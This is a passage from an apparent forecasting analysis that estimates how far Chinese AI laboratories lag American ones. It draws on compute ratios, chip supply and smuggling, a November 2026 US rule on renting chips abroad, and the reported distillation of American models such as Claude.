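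The American figure needs some care because TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the best chips for American designers, and American laboratories do not get all of them. One year's output also differs from the stock of chips in use. Chips that China imported earlier keep working, so a laboratory's R would approach the production ratio only gradually, as old chips wore out or became obsolete.

Chinese chips are both scarcer and less powerful. According to Feith, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Counting chips one for one would therefore understate the compute ratio by a factor of five to eight, and the lag by seven to nine months.

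Converting by peak speed still leaves an error, because a processor does not run at its peak while it waits for data. AI chips need very fast memory, and China cannot make enough of it. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, about 16 percent of Huawei's 2026 AI chips have Chinese-made memory. The others depend on stockpiles, smuggled parts or slower substitutes. Software also limits speed. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its code from Nvidia's programming platform to Huawei's, and until it finishes, it will not get the full speed listed in Huawei's specifications. If a Chinese laboratory achieves half the fraction of its chips' peak speed that an American one does, its true R is twice the apparent R and its lag is 3.1 months longer.

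Manufacturers can make up for weaker components by using more of them, but this is less efficient. The AI Futures Project noted that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a large system of linked AI chips, needed about twice the chip area and twice the memory area to match Nvidia's leading server, even with Taiwanese processors and South Korean memory. The group expected systems using parts from SMIC and Chinese memory makers to be even less efficient.

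Chipmaking tools limit how quickly any of this can change. The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuits with light of very short wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Digital Watch's *AI gap reflects China’s growing technological ambitions* cites Reuters reporting that China had built a working EUV prototype but had not yet made a functioning chip with it. SMIC uses older machines that print with deep-ultraviolet light, and it gets fewer good chips from each wafer.

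Much of that older equipment is foreign too, and IFP wants to extend controls on the best deep-ultraviolet machines to all of China. The AI Futures Project thought China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stayed mediocre, but only in the late 2030s if enforcement became strict. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese hardware is catching up on several measures, but treats manufacturing as the first bottleneck. Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia.

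Other statistics make Chinese chipmaking look stronger. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* puts China's self-sufficiency in AI chips at 41 percent by 2025, up from under 10 percent in 2020. This is compatible with Huawei's output being 1 or 2 percent of American output. Self-sufficiency is weak evidence about R because it measures the domestic share of the chips China buys, which rises when imports fall even if domestic factories make no more chips.

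### Money and electricity

Capital spending is an independent check on the compute ratio. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle will spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance are projected to spend about $102 billion, so the ratio is 7.5. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that sanctions had made compute about 60 percent more expensive in China. If that still holds, the American companies would buy about 12 times as much compute, which is between IFP's two figures.

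Start-ups are more constrained than these companies. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, although state-backed funds that the comparison may miss make up some of the difference. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* names export controls and limited capital as constraints on Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups. More money would help Moonshot or Z.ai outbid other Chinese buyers for chips, but it would help China as a whole much less, because the supply of chips would hardly change.

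Forecasters who rely on spending plans can mistakenly count announced capacity as installed. If compute grows fivefold a year, crediting a follower today with everything it plans to have running in a year overstates its compute fivefold and shortens its forecast lag by 7.1 months. The same error can inflate estimates of the leader's compute, since opponents and regulators blocked or delayed dozens of American data-centre projects in the first quarter of 2026, according to IFP. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian finds this habit throughout the debate about China, where observers mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities.

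Her warning applies best to electricity, where China has a large lead, though electricity can't substitute for chips. China added more than 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2025, but that figure is a maximum, like a chip's peak speed, and the plants reach it only in good weather.

Power shortages could still matter by slowing the leader. IFP cites a projection that data centres will use 9 to 17 percent of American electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5 percent in 2024, and new transmission lines take about ten years to plan, permit and build. If these limits held American compute growth to threefold a year from now on while Chinese compute grew fivefold, R would fall from 16 to 9.6 after one year and to 5.8 after two, but the two sides would not be level for almost five and a half years. China would also need its chip supply to grow fivefold a year, which its factories cannot yet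 provide. Energy therefore deserves little weight in a forecast about 2027, but it could be decisive in one about the mid-2030s, because Chinese factories may have eased the chip shortage by then.

### Whether scarcity breeds efficiency

The model assumes both sides have equally good methods. Some observers think this underrates Chinese developers, whose lack of chips has forced them to be inventive.

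DeepSeek's researchers developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while running, and a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that needs less compute. Chinese laboratories lead the world in research on efficiency, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. Companies with little compute may also take risks that rivals with more compute avoid, because a failed small training run wastes less.

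DeepSeek-R1 is a less striking result of this than it looks. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, against 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. A tenfold ratio should mean a lag of 10.2 months, yet R1 came out four months after o1. But the estimate for o1 is speculative, and reasoning was a single large advance that several laboratories copied within months. DeepSeek was not especially poor, either. Early reports gave a training budget of $6 million, whereas the AI Futures Project cites later analysis that put the real cost nearer $1.6 billion. The sums cover different things, since the second reflects the large stock of chips that DeepSeek bought before sanctions took hold. DeepSeek learned how to make the final run cheap by experimenting on those chips.

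In reply to the scarcity argument, Epoch AI argues that efficiency closes a gap between actors only if it gives more help to the one with less compute, and it sees little reason to expect that. Testing whether a method works at scale takes a lot of compute, so laboratories with more of it have an advantage in finding good methods. For example, OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws (rules that predict how performance improves with compute) and reasoning models.

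For scarcity to offset a 16-fold compute disadvantage through better methods alone, a follower's methods would, by this formula, have to be 16 times as efficient as the leader's. The follower would need to be two and a half years ahead in methods if they improve threefold a year, or about a year and a half ahead if they improve sixfold. It would also have to keep those methods secret from its richer rivals, and Chinese companies publish many of theirs.

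A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that shortages of chips and good data had led some Chinese laboratories to distil Claude instead of building their own infrastructure. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he thought copying could keep narrowing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance pull ahead.

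Epoch AI admits its evidence is limited, but its position is the stronger one. A sensible forecast assumes in its central case that scarcity gives the follower no advantage, and tests a twofold advantage as an optimistic case. A twofold advantage would halve R and shorten the lag by 3.1 months.

### An unaided date for Astra

These numbers give a date by which a Chinese developer would match Astra without help from other developers' models. The calculation counts from 3 September 2026 and assumes that R stays constant, which makes the lag equal to the catch-up time.

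| Compute counted | R | Methods improve 3-fold a year | Methods improve 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top laboratories, including rented chips | 16 | September 2027 | June 2027 |
| Chinese output in 2026, high estimate | 43 | January 2028 | October 2027 |
| Chinese output in 2026, low estimate | 111 | May 2028 | January 2028 |

The first row is the best guide to 2027, because Chinese developers will still have the foreign chips they already own and, unless governments intervene, most of those they rent. The other rows assume that China has only the chips it makes. A constant seven-month lag would give April 2027, and all the dates are later than that. IFP's ratio and the AI Futures Project's sanctions estimate both come from groups that favour tighter controls, and a high R makes the controls look effective. If IFP's lower ratio of 10 is right for laboratories, the dates in the first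 row would be about two months earlier.

### Europe and the "bridge powers"

The same method works for states that have never had a laboratory at the frontier. Researchers at the University of Oxford have proposed that mid-sized states, which they call "bridge powers", pool their compute. According to the AI Futures Project, all countries other than the United States and China held 10 percent of the world's advanced chips, so such a coalition could have at most that share. How close it could come to an American leader with 15 to 20 percent depends on how much of that 10 percent it could put into one project.

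| Part of the 10 percent in one project | R | Lag if methods improve 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.5 to 2 | 1.8 to 3.1 months |
| One third | 4.5 to 6 | 6.7 to 7.9 months |
| One tenth | 15 to 20 | 12.0 to 13.3 months |

The first row's assumption is unrealistic, though it would put the coalition level with the AI Futures Project's merged Chinese programme. Most of the chips belong to companies that have customers for them, including foreign ones. 80,000 Hours reports that ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway and that Chinese firms rent a lot of capacity in Malaysia and Singapore. Governments would have to buy out those contracts or build new data centres. They would also have to agree on who hosts the machines, who appoints the researchers and who may use the finished model.

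Buying new chips would be expensive. The five American companies in the Goldman Sachs projection will spend an average of about $153 billion each in 2026. To hold R at 4 against one of them, and so stay about six months behind, a coalition would need to spend roughly $38 billion this year and increase its budget as fast as its rival does. Alibaba, by comparison, plans to invest $53 billion over three years. The coalition would also compete for scarce hardware. Amazon has warned that it will not have enough computing power to meet its customers' demand this year or next.

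Mid-sized states have some advantages over China. They can legally buy the best American chips, so they avoid the extra cost of sanctions. Some of them also control parts of the supply chain that the United States needs, such as ASML's lithography machines in the Netherlands and Samsung's memory in South Korea. That gives them leverage if Washington restricts their access to chips.

scaling01 remarks that Europe has the money and the talent but has not made a serious attempt to compete. The formula leaves out Europe's problem, because R measures the compute of an organisation that already knows how to train a frontier model, and a new coalition would have to assemble one first. One tenth of the available chips is a more plausible assumption than one third, and it puts a working coalition about a year behind. Negotiating, building and recruiting would add to that delay. A forecast for the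 bridge powers should therefore be conditional on a funded agreement and count time from when the chips are running.

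## Counting foreign chips and rented computing power

In the ratio of 16 between the compute of top American and Chinese laboratories, the Chinese figure includes many chips that Chinese companies did not make and some that they do not own. 80,000 Hours projects that American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, and argues that the United States should cut off this supply. Governments can end access to some of this compute within weeks, but other chips will keep working for years whatever a government does. A forecaster therefore has to split the follower's compute by how it was obtained.

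| Source | What a government can stop | How fast the follower's compute falls |
|---|---|---|
| Own production | Sales of foreign tools, parts and servicing | Over years, as machines fail or fall behind |
| Purchases under licence | Future deliveries | Gradually, because delivered chips keep working |
| Stockpiles | Restocking | Not at all until the stock runs out |
| Smuggling | Some future shipments | Gradually, because chips already in the country keep working |
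| Renting abroad | The service itself | Within weeks or months |

### What is known about each source

In the largest known breach of American chip controls, TSMC made about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside a finished chip) for Huawei, which had ordered them through a Chinese proxy company. Lennart Heim estimated in ChinaTalk in 2025 that their combined computing power equaled about 1 million Nvidia H100s. An H100 has about 0.29 times the peak performance of a B300, so the dies equaled roughly 290,000 B300s. Huawei would need two to five years to produce that much computing power at the rate IFP estimated for 2026.

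These dies belong with the stockpiles. A forecaster who counts every Huawei chip as domestic production will mistake a one-time supply for output that Chinese factories can repeat. If Huawei is still using up the dies, its current output already includes them, so adding them to that output also counts them twice.

News of the December 2024 American restrictions leaked in July, and according to Heim, Chinese companies also stockpiled enough high-bandwidth memory to last several years. Steady chip output in the first year after a ban is therefore weak evidence that the ban has failed.

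Smuggling appears to have supplied far fewer chips than Huawei got from TSMC. Heim wrote that estimates typically ran to tens of thousands of smuggled chips. 80,000 Hours reports that one network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth after replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 5,300 chips, or half a percent of what Huawei got from TSMC. Both figures are probably too low for 2026, since Heim's is over a year old and the other comes from a criminal case that covers only one network.

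Licensed purchases are easy to overestimate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips, which opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Its conditions cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the number shipped to American users. But the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off on buying H200s to protect domestic chipmakers. The approval and the cap determine how many H200s China could have bought, but a forecaster should count only those that Nvidia delivered. In 2026, Chinese firms did buy more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits.

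80,000 Hours says renting is the largest of the foreign channels but gives no figure for the rented share. In one of its examples, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in 2025, where they had rented about 300 servers, or some 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server. They carried their training data in suitcases of hard drives because sending it over the internet could have taken months, and they planned to fly home with the trained model.

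Rented and smuggled chips can be hard to tell apart. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia and is also suspected of diverting chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Restricting smuggling can also increase renting. After Malaysia began requiring export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent, but Chinese customers can still rent chips that stay in Malaysia. Better figures may come from Malaysia, which plans to require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

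### The rental rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could generally rent them abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides "significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Most chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company.

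The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or 223 B300s would exceed it. Networked sites count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings.

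At 16 bits, the limit equals 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, a cluster at the limit would need about five months to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 and more than four years to repeat that of OpenAI's o1, based on Epoch AI's estimates of the computation each model required. Chinese companies can still rent enough computing power for experiments and serving some users, but not enough to train a new flagship model.

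The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, as National Law Review points out. It also exempts systems that only recommend products or content, and the bureau can license any other arrangement case by case.

### When a rule begins to bite

Treating a rule as enforced on the day the government publishes it is a common error. The press gave different dates for the US rule restricting Chinese firms' use of overseas computing. The Associated Press reported that it took effect immediately, on 16 November, while Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* said that the requirements would start in 90 days. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, but operators already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.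 Shipments already on their way had until 21 December to arrive, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

Some export rules are never enforced or are soon suspended. The US government published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips, in January 2025 and never enforced it. It published another export rule on 30 September 2025 and suspended it for a year from 10 November, according to the Federal Register (2025). The rental rule could also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations.

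Companies may also react before they have to. The bureau now claims that a control from 2023 already applied to data centres where Chinese customers used more than half of the computing power, so operators may fear penalties for past business. Nvidia told data-centre operators in early November that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. After the rule came out, Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters article in The Business Times, reports both events, citing the Financial Times and The Information. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that Asia now has spare computing capacity, which suggests some Chinese tenants have already left.

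The useful quantity is therefore the share of rented compute that the follower has lost by a given date. The follower could lose some of it before the February deadline and still have some afterward.

### From lost compute to months

If a follower loses a share s of its compute and the leader loses nothing, R rises to R / (1 − s). The formula for the unaided lag then gives the added months. The table starts from an R of 16 and assumes the leader's compute grows fivefold a year.

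| Share of compute lost | New R | Added lag if methods improve 3-fold a year | Added lag if methods improve 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 21.3 | 1.3 months | 1.0 months |
| 50 percent | 32 | 3.1 months | 2.4 months |
| 75 percent | 64 | 6.1 months | 4.9 months |

If Chinese laboratories rent half of their compute and lose access to all of that rented capacity, their unaided lag at the slower rate of improvement grows from 12.3 months to 15.4. The unaided date for matching GPT-6 Astra then moves from September to December 2027. If they replace half of the lost capacity elsewhere, the net loss is 25 percent of their compute and the delay is 1.3 months. Moonshot has already stepped up its efforts to rent compute in Europe, according to Reuters.

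The one-half is an illustration, but 80,000 Hours' figure of two-thirds is a rough ceiling for the whole country. If China lost every American chip, including those it had bought or smuggled, R would rise to 48 and the lag would grow by 4.9 months. Losing rented chips would account for only part of that increase. A single company can depend far more heavily on renting. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do.

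### Chips for training and chips for serving users

The calculation wrongly treats all chips as interchangeable. Training a large model requires thousands of closely linked chips running together for weeks or months. Serving users is easier to divide among smaller groups of chips in different places. A million graphics cards could therefore help a Chinese company answer customers' questions but be of little use for training its next flagship model.

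If a company trains mainly on rented chips and serves users on chips it owns, losing the rented chips cuts its training compute by a larger share than its total compute. Suppose rented chips make up half of its total compute but 80 percent of its training compute, and R is 16 for both. If it loses the rented chips, R for training rises to 80, and the lag grows by 7.1 months instead of the 3.1 months that losing half would add. Moving its own chips from serving users to training would help only if those chips were suitable for training.

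No single conversion rate between chips works for both training models and serving users. According to specifications listed by Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin chip has 25 times the peak low-precision speed of Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT, but only about five times the memory bandwidth. Bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can generate text, so the Huawei chip compares much better for serving users. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

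Training and serving users have overlapped more since developers began training models to reason, because this training requires a model to generate huge numbers of answers, which is the same work as serving users. Heim criticised the American government for allowing sales of Nvidia's H20 for so long, because the chip suited serving and there was evidence that it also helped to produce reasoning models. Chips for serving therefore deserve some weight in an estimate of training compute, and more as reasoning training grows.

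### Why released models show the loss late

A model released this month was trained with compute that its developer used months ago. Developers can also keep improving a finished model before they need another large training run. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that limits on rented compute mainly affect pretraining, the long first stage that gives a new flagship its basic abilities. He expected American defences against distillation to take effect sooner, because they disrupt the later training behind intermediate releases.

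A delay at Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, shows why forecasters need to check what causes delays. The company planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date. Tom's Hardware blamed reduced access to chips. An anonymous source told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Reuters' account is more plausible because the rule was only a week old when Reuters reported the delay. That same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model.

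The effect on Moonshot should be clearer. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so its next major model would be due around January 2027. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that Kimi K4 could slip to the middle of 2027, and that the interval between major releases could grow to 12 months or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas compute. This is one anonymous estimate of a worst case. If it is right, the first visible effect of the rule will be the lack of a major release in early 2027, and the absence of a decline in Chinese models in December 2026 would be almost no evidence of whether the rule is working.

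A forecast about Chinese developers as a group should change less than one about Moonshot alone. Z.ai and DeepSeek have both been adapting their systems to Huawei's chips, so either could take the Chinese lead while Moonshot looks for computing capacity.

### Whose chips are in the Gulf?

The Gulf states import American chips openly, under licence. The November rule requires licences for shipments to the United Arab Emirates, except for deals that involve only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Foreign companies may run the chips after they arrive. When OpenAI announced Stargate UAE in May 2025, it said that the Emirati company G42 would build a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

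A chip should count towards the actor that decides what runs on it. A Malaysian data centre that trains a Chinese company's model adds to China's compute for as long as the lease lasts, and a cluster that OpenAI operates in Abu Dhabi adds to OpenAI's. Import statistics don't record who controls the chips. Suppose a Gulf state hosts 100,000 chips, foreign tenants control 80,000 of them, and the leading American laboratory has a million of the same type. Counting every imported chip gives an R of 10 and an unaided lag of 10.2 months if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Counting only the 20,000 chips the host controls gives an R of 50 and a lag of 17.3 months.

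A foreign-operated cluster gives its host state a frontier capability of its own only if a local laboratory controls enough of the chips for a full training run and its licences allow that use. The laboratory must also own the weights and have staff who can train the model without the foreign operator. A state that only buys access to an American model running on its territory can lose that access when the contract ends.

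Seizing the machines would not solve the problem for long, even if the host had the staff to run them. Washington could stop further deliveries. If it did, and the leader's compute kept growing fivefold a year, the host's R would grow fivefold in the first year and its lag would increase by 7.1 months.

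## Estimating the help from other developers' models

A follower short of chips can also query a richer rival's model and train its own model on the answers. In the formula for the lag, m is the factor by which this help multiplies the follower's effective compute. The evidence, which is mostly indirect, supports values of about 2 to 4, which would shorten the lag by two and a half to six months.

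### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains its own model, the student, on answers from a stronger model, the teacher. A developer that wants a better programming model collects programming tasks, has the teacher solve them, and discards the poor answers, such as code that fails tests. It then trains the student to predict the remaining answers word by word, ideally along with the reasoning that led to them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that developers can target particular skills because they choose the prompts.

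Distillation reduces the search for solutions needed to train the student. The teacher's developer may have paid for thousands of failed attempts before its model could solve a hard problem, while the student is trained only on the worked solution. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes that the original 2015 technique also trained the student on the probabilities behind the teacher's choice of words. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal enough for that, so rivals can train only on the text.

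Skill in mathematics and programming transfers well through distillation because a written solution contains most of the method. Factual knowledge transfers badly, and according to Epoch AI, OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tests that need a lot of recall. Safeguards don't transfer either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied answers contained little about those subjects. The results are also unpredictable. Lambert notes that some teacher models make a student model worse.

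A student model still needs reinforcement learning after distillation. It has been trained on the teacher's successes but hasn't practised recovering from its own mistakes, so it must attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute used in reinforcement learning, and another model's attempts cannot replace them. Distillation therefore gives reinforcement learning a better starting point but does not remove its largest use of compute. Distillation isn't essential either, since DeepSeek also trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions, although this was less efficient. Developers can also pay human experts to write solutions, as American laboratories do.

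### What American developers allege

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. OpenAI and Google also reported distillation campaigns, in less detail. According to Senate testimony by the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026), all three American companies said distillation without permission breached their terms of service.

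In September, Anthropic named seven companies and gave counts for five of them. The daily averages below assume that Alibaba's and Moonshot's campaigns ran from the start of May to the end of July.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
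| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two companies were SenseTime and MiniMax. The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor measure of which company relied most on Claude. DeepSeek's total was about a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was half as high.

Many of these exchanges were not training examples. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up material that it had already collected. Anthropic also says Alibaba's campaign contributed to Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but most of the 151 million exchanges came too late to help train Qwen3.7-Max, which was already the best Chinese model on 19 May. Any benefit from those later exchanges should appear in later models.

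Counts from separate disclosures can overlap. In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to Kundu in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. Adding this figure to the 151 million would count the exchanges from May and early June twice.

Three American security agencies made similar accusations on 8 September. MeriTalk reported that they named six companies, including StepFun, which Anthropic had not named, and said the six had extracted billions of tokens (word fragments) from American models since late 2024. The Chinese embassy had called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

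Outsiders can't check the counts, because only the company that runs a model sees who queries it. Some evidence doesn't depend on the accusers. Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes call themselves Claude or ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But the web is now full of chatbots' answers, so a model could acquire these traits from that text without its developer querying Claude.

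Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation because it competes with these companies and wants Congress to outlaw large-scale distillation. But the accusation could also hurt Anthropic, since investors will also hear that its models are easy to copy. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, connected the Alibaba dispute to Anthropic's plans for a stock-market listing and the question of whether it can defend its lead.

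### What the experiments measured

The best public evidence on the size of the effect comes from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 by training four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on its answers. Access is not in dispute because R1 is DeepSeek's own model. Epoch AI gives the results, with model size in active parameters, the ones a model uses for each word.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (hard competition mathematics) | MATH (easier competition problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
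|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept 97 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 87 percent on GPQA, where the smallest student scored little above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Epoch AI estimates that distillation helped as much as increasing pre-training compute several times on GPQA and several hundred times or more ("multiple orders of magnitude") on MATH. A value of m based only on mathematics scores would therefore be far too high for general capability.

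A July 2026 study in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics compares a small model before and after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. The small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent, Hindustan Times reports. The description fits the R1 experiment, so the study probably examines the same student models in more detail and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The rough tripling of the score doesn't mean that m equals 3, because test scores don't rise in proportion to compute.

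Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used distillation alongside other improvements, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper bound on distillation's effect. The factor is also a reduction in data, which may not equal the reduction in compute.

These experiments could overstate the help, because DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning to train on, whereas American companies now hide much of their models' reasoning from customers. They could also understate it, because Chinese laboratories appear to have far more material than the experiments used. Distilling R1 took around 4 billion tokens, while Lambert estimates that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion.

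### From experiments to months

According to ChinaTalk, IFP used evidence such as the R1 experiments to estimate that distillation reduces the unaided lead, which it puts at 13 months, by about 6.5 months.

In the formula, this result corresponds to an m of 4. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, worth 13 months in total, so 6.5 months is worth two doublings, or a factor of 4:

ln(16/4) / (k + a) = ½ × ln 16 / (k + a) = ½ × 13 months = 6.5 months.

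Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks the Chinese lag could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times. For the lag to double, m must equal the square root of R, which is 4 if R is 16 and 3.2 if R is 10, so "almost double" implies a slightly smaller m. Khan's multiplier is therefore close to IFP's, although the article starts from a gap of only three to six months. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a developer do several times more with its compute, but not ten times more.

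This agreement would be more reassuring if somebody had measured m at a frontier laboratory. Without such a measurement, a forecaster can calculate what value of m would produce the six-month lag that the ECI showed on the day of Astra's release, assuming compute grows fivefold a year.

| Yearly gain from better methods | m needed if R is 16 | m needed if R is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.1 | 2.6 |
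| 6-fold | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 10-fold | 2.3 | 1.4 |

If methods improve quickly and R is near 10, the measured lag can be explained with very little help from distillation. Estimates of the three quantities that come from different sources need to be checked for consistency. For example, combining IFP's m of 4 with an R of 16 and a sixfold yearly gain from methods gives a lag of 4.9 months, over a month less than the measured one. The table assumes that the leader's methods reach the follower at once. If they took four months, the 4.1 in the first row would become 6.0.

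ChinaTalk argues that following the leader is worth more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only part of the benefit. American labs pay a premium for new training data and practice environments, which sellers offer more widely and cheaply a few months later. A follower can wait and spend the savings on something else. The value of m found by working backwards from the measured lag already includes any such benefit, so a forecaster who uses it shouldn't add months for cheaper data.

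The America First Policy Institute's advocacy paper *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* gives a much higher estimate, suggesting that the American lead without distillation "might be far larger than seven months". It argues that a steady lag of a few months fits a cycle of copying better than it fits independent invention. But the formula gives a steady lag whenever R is constant, even if m is 1, so the steadiness is weak evidence for copying.

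Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to the later training of Chinese models, or that anyone can easily express its effect in months. He called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, though he thought the larger totals of Moonshot and MiniMax could "meaningfully improve" that training. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee in April that distillation gives only limited help and that Chinese laboratories also produce real innovations. Both assessments predate Anthropic's much larger September counts. More data doesn't answer their main objections, however, because a student model still needs its own reinforcement learning and its developer still needs researchers who can use the copied answers.

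At an R of 16, the measured lag fits either an m of 4 with methods that improve threefold a year or an m of 3 with methods that improve sixfold a year. An m of 2 is a reasonable low case, particularly for a forecaster who thinks IFP's compute ratio is too high.

### Why a copier may not overtake

In practice, m falls towards 1 as the student approaches the best model it can query, because distillation helps most when the teacher can do many things that the student can't. The formula treats m as constant, so if m were larger than R, the lag would be negative, meaning that a follower could overtake the leader by copying it. Copying also takes time. Epoch AI notes that even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run. The leader would keep improving during that time.

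This problem is one reported motive for ByteDance's ban on distilling rivals' models. AI Under Heaven also cites a report by The Information that the company wanted to avoid angering the White House, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had warned in July 2024 that China would always be a follower if it kept imitating.

A distilled model can sometimes outperform the model it learned from. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was once ahead of the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to distillation from unfinished versions of Opus. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, cites the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as evidence against the White House's claim that distilled models fall short of the originals. Both cases are compatible with a limit on how much a developer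 can gain by copying another's models, because Anthropic could learn from unreleased versions of its own model and the GLM 5.1 example covers only one skill.

The closer a follower is to the frontier, the smaller the advance it needs to make on its own to get ahead, such as a better training method or a large new supply of chips. A forecaster should estimate the probability of such an advance separately from the trend in catching up, because extending a trend of shrinking gaps past zero assumes that the follower will keep improving at the same rate when it has no stronger model to learn from.

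### The defences of autumn 2026

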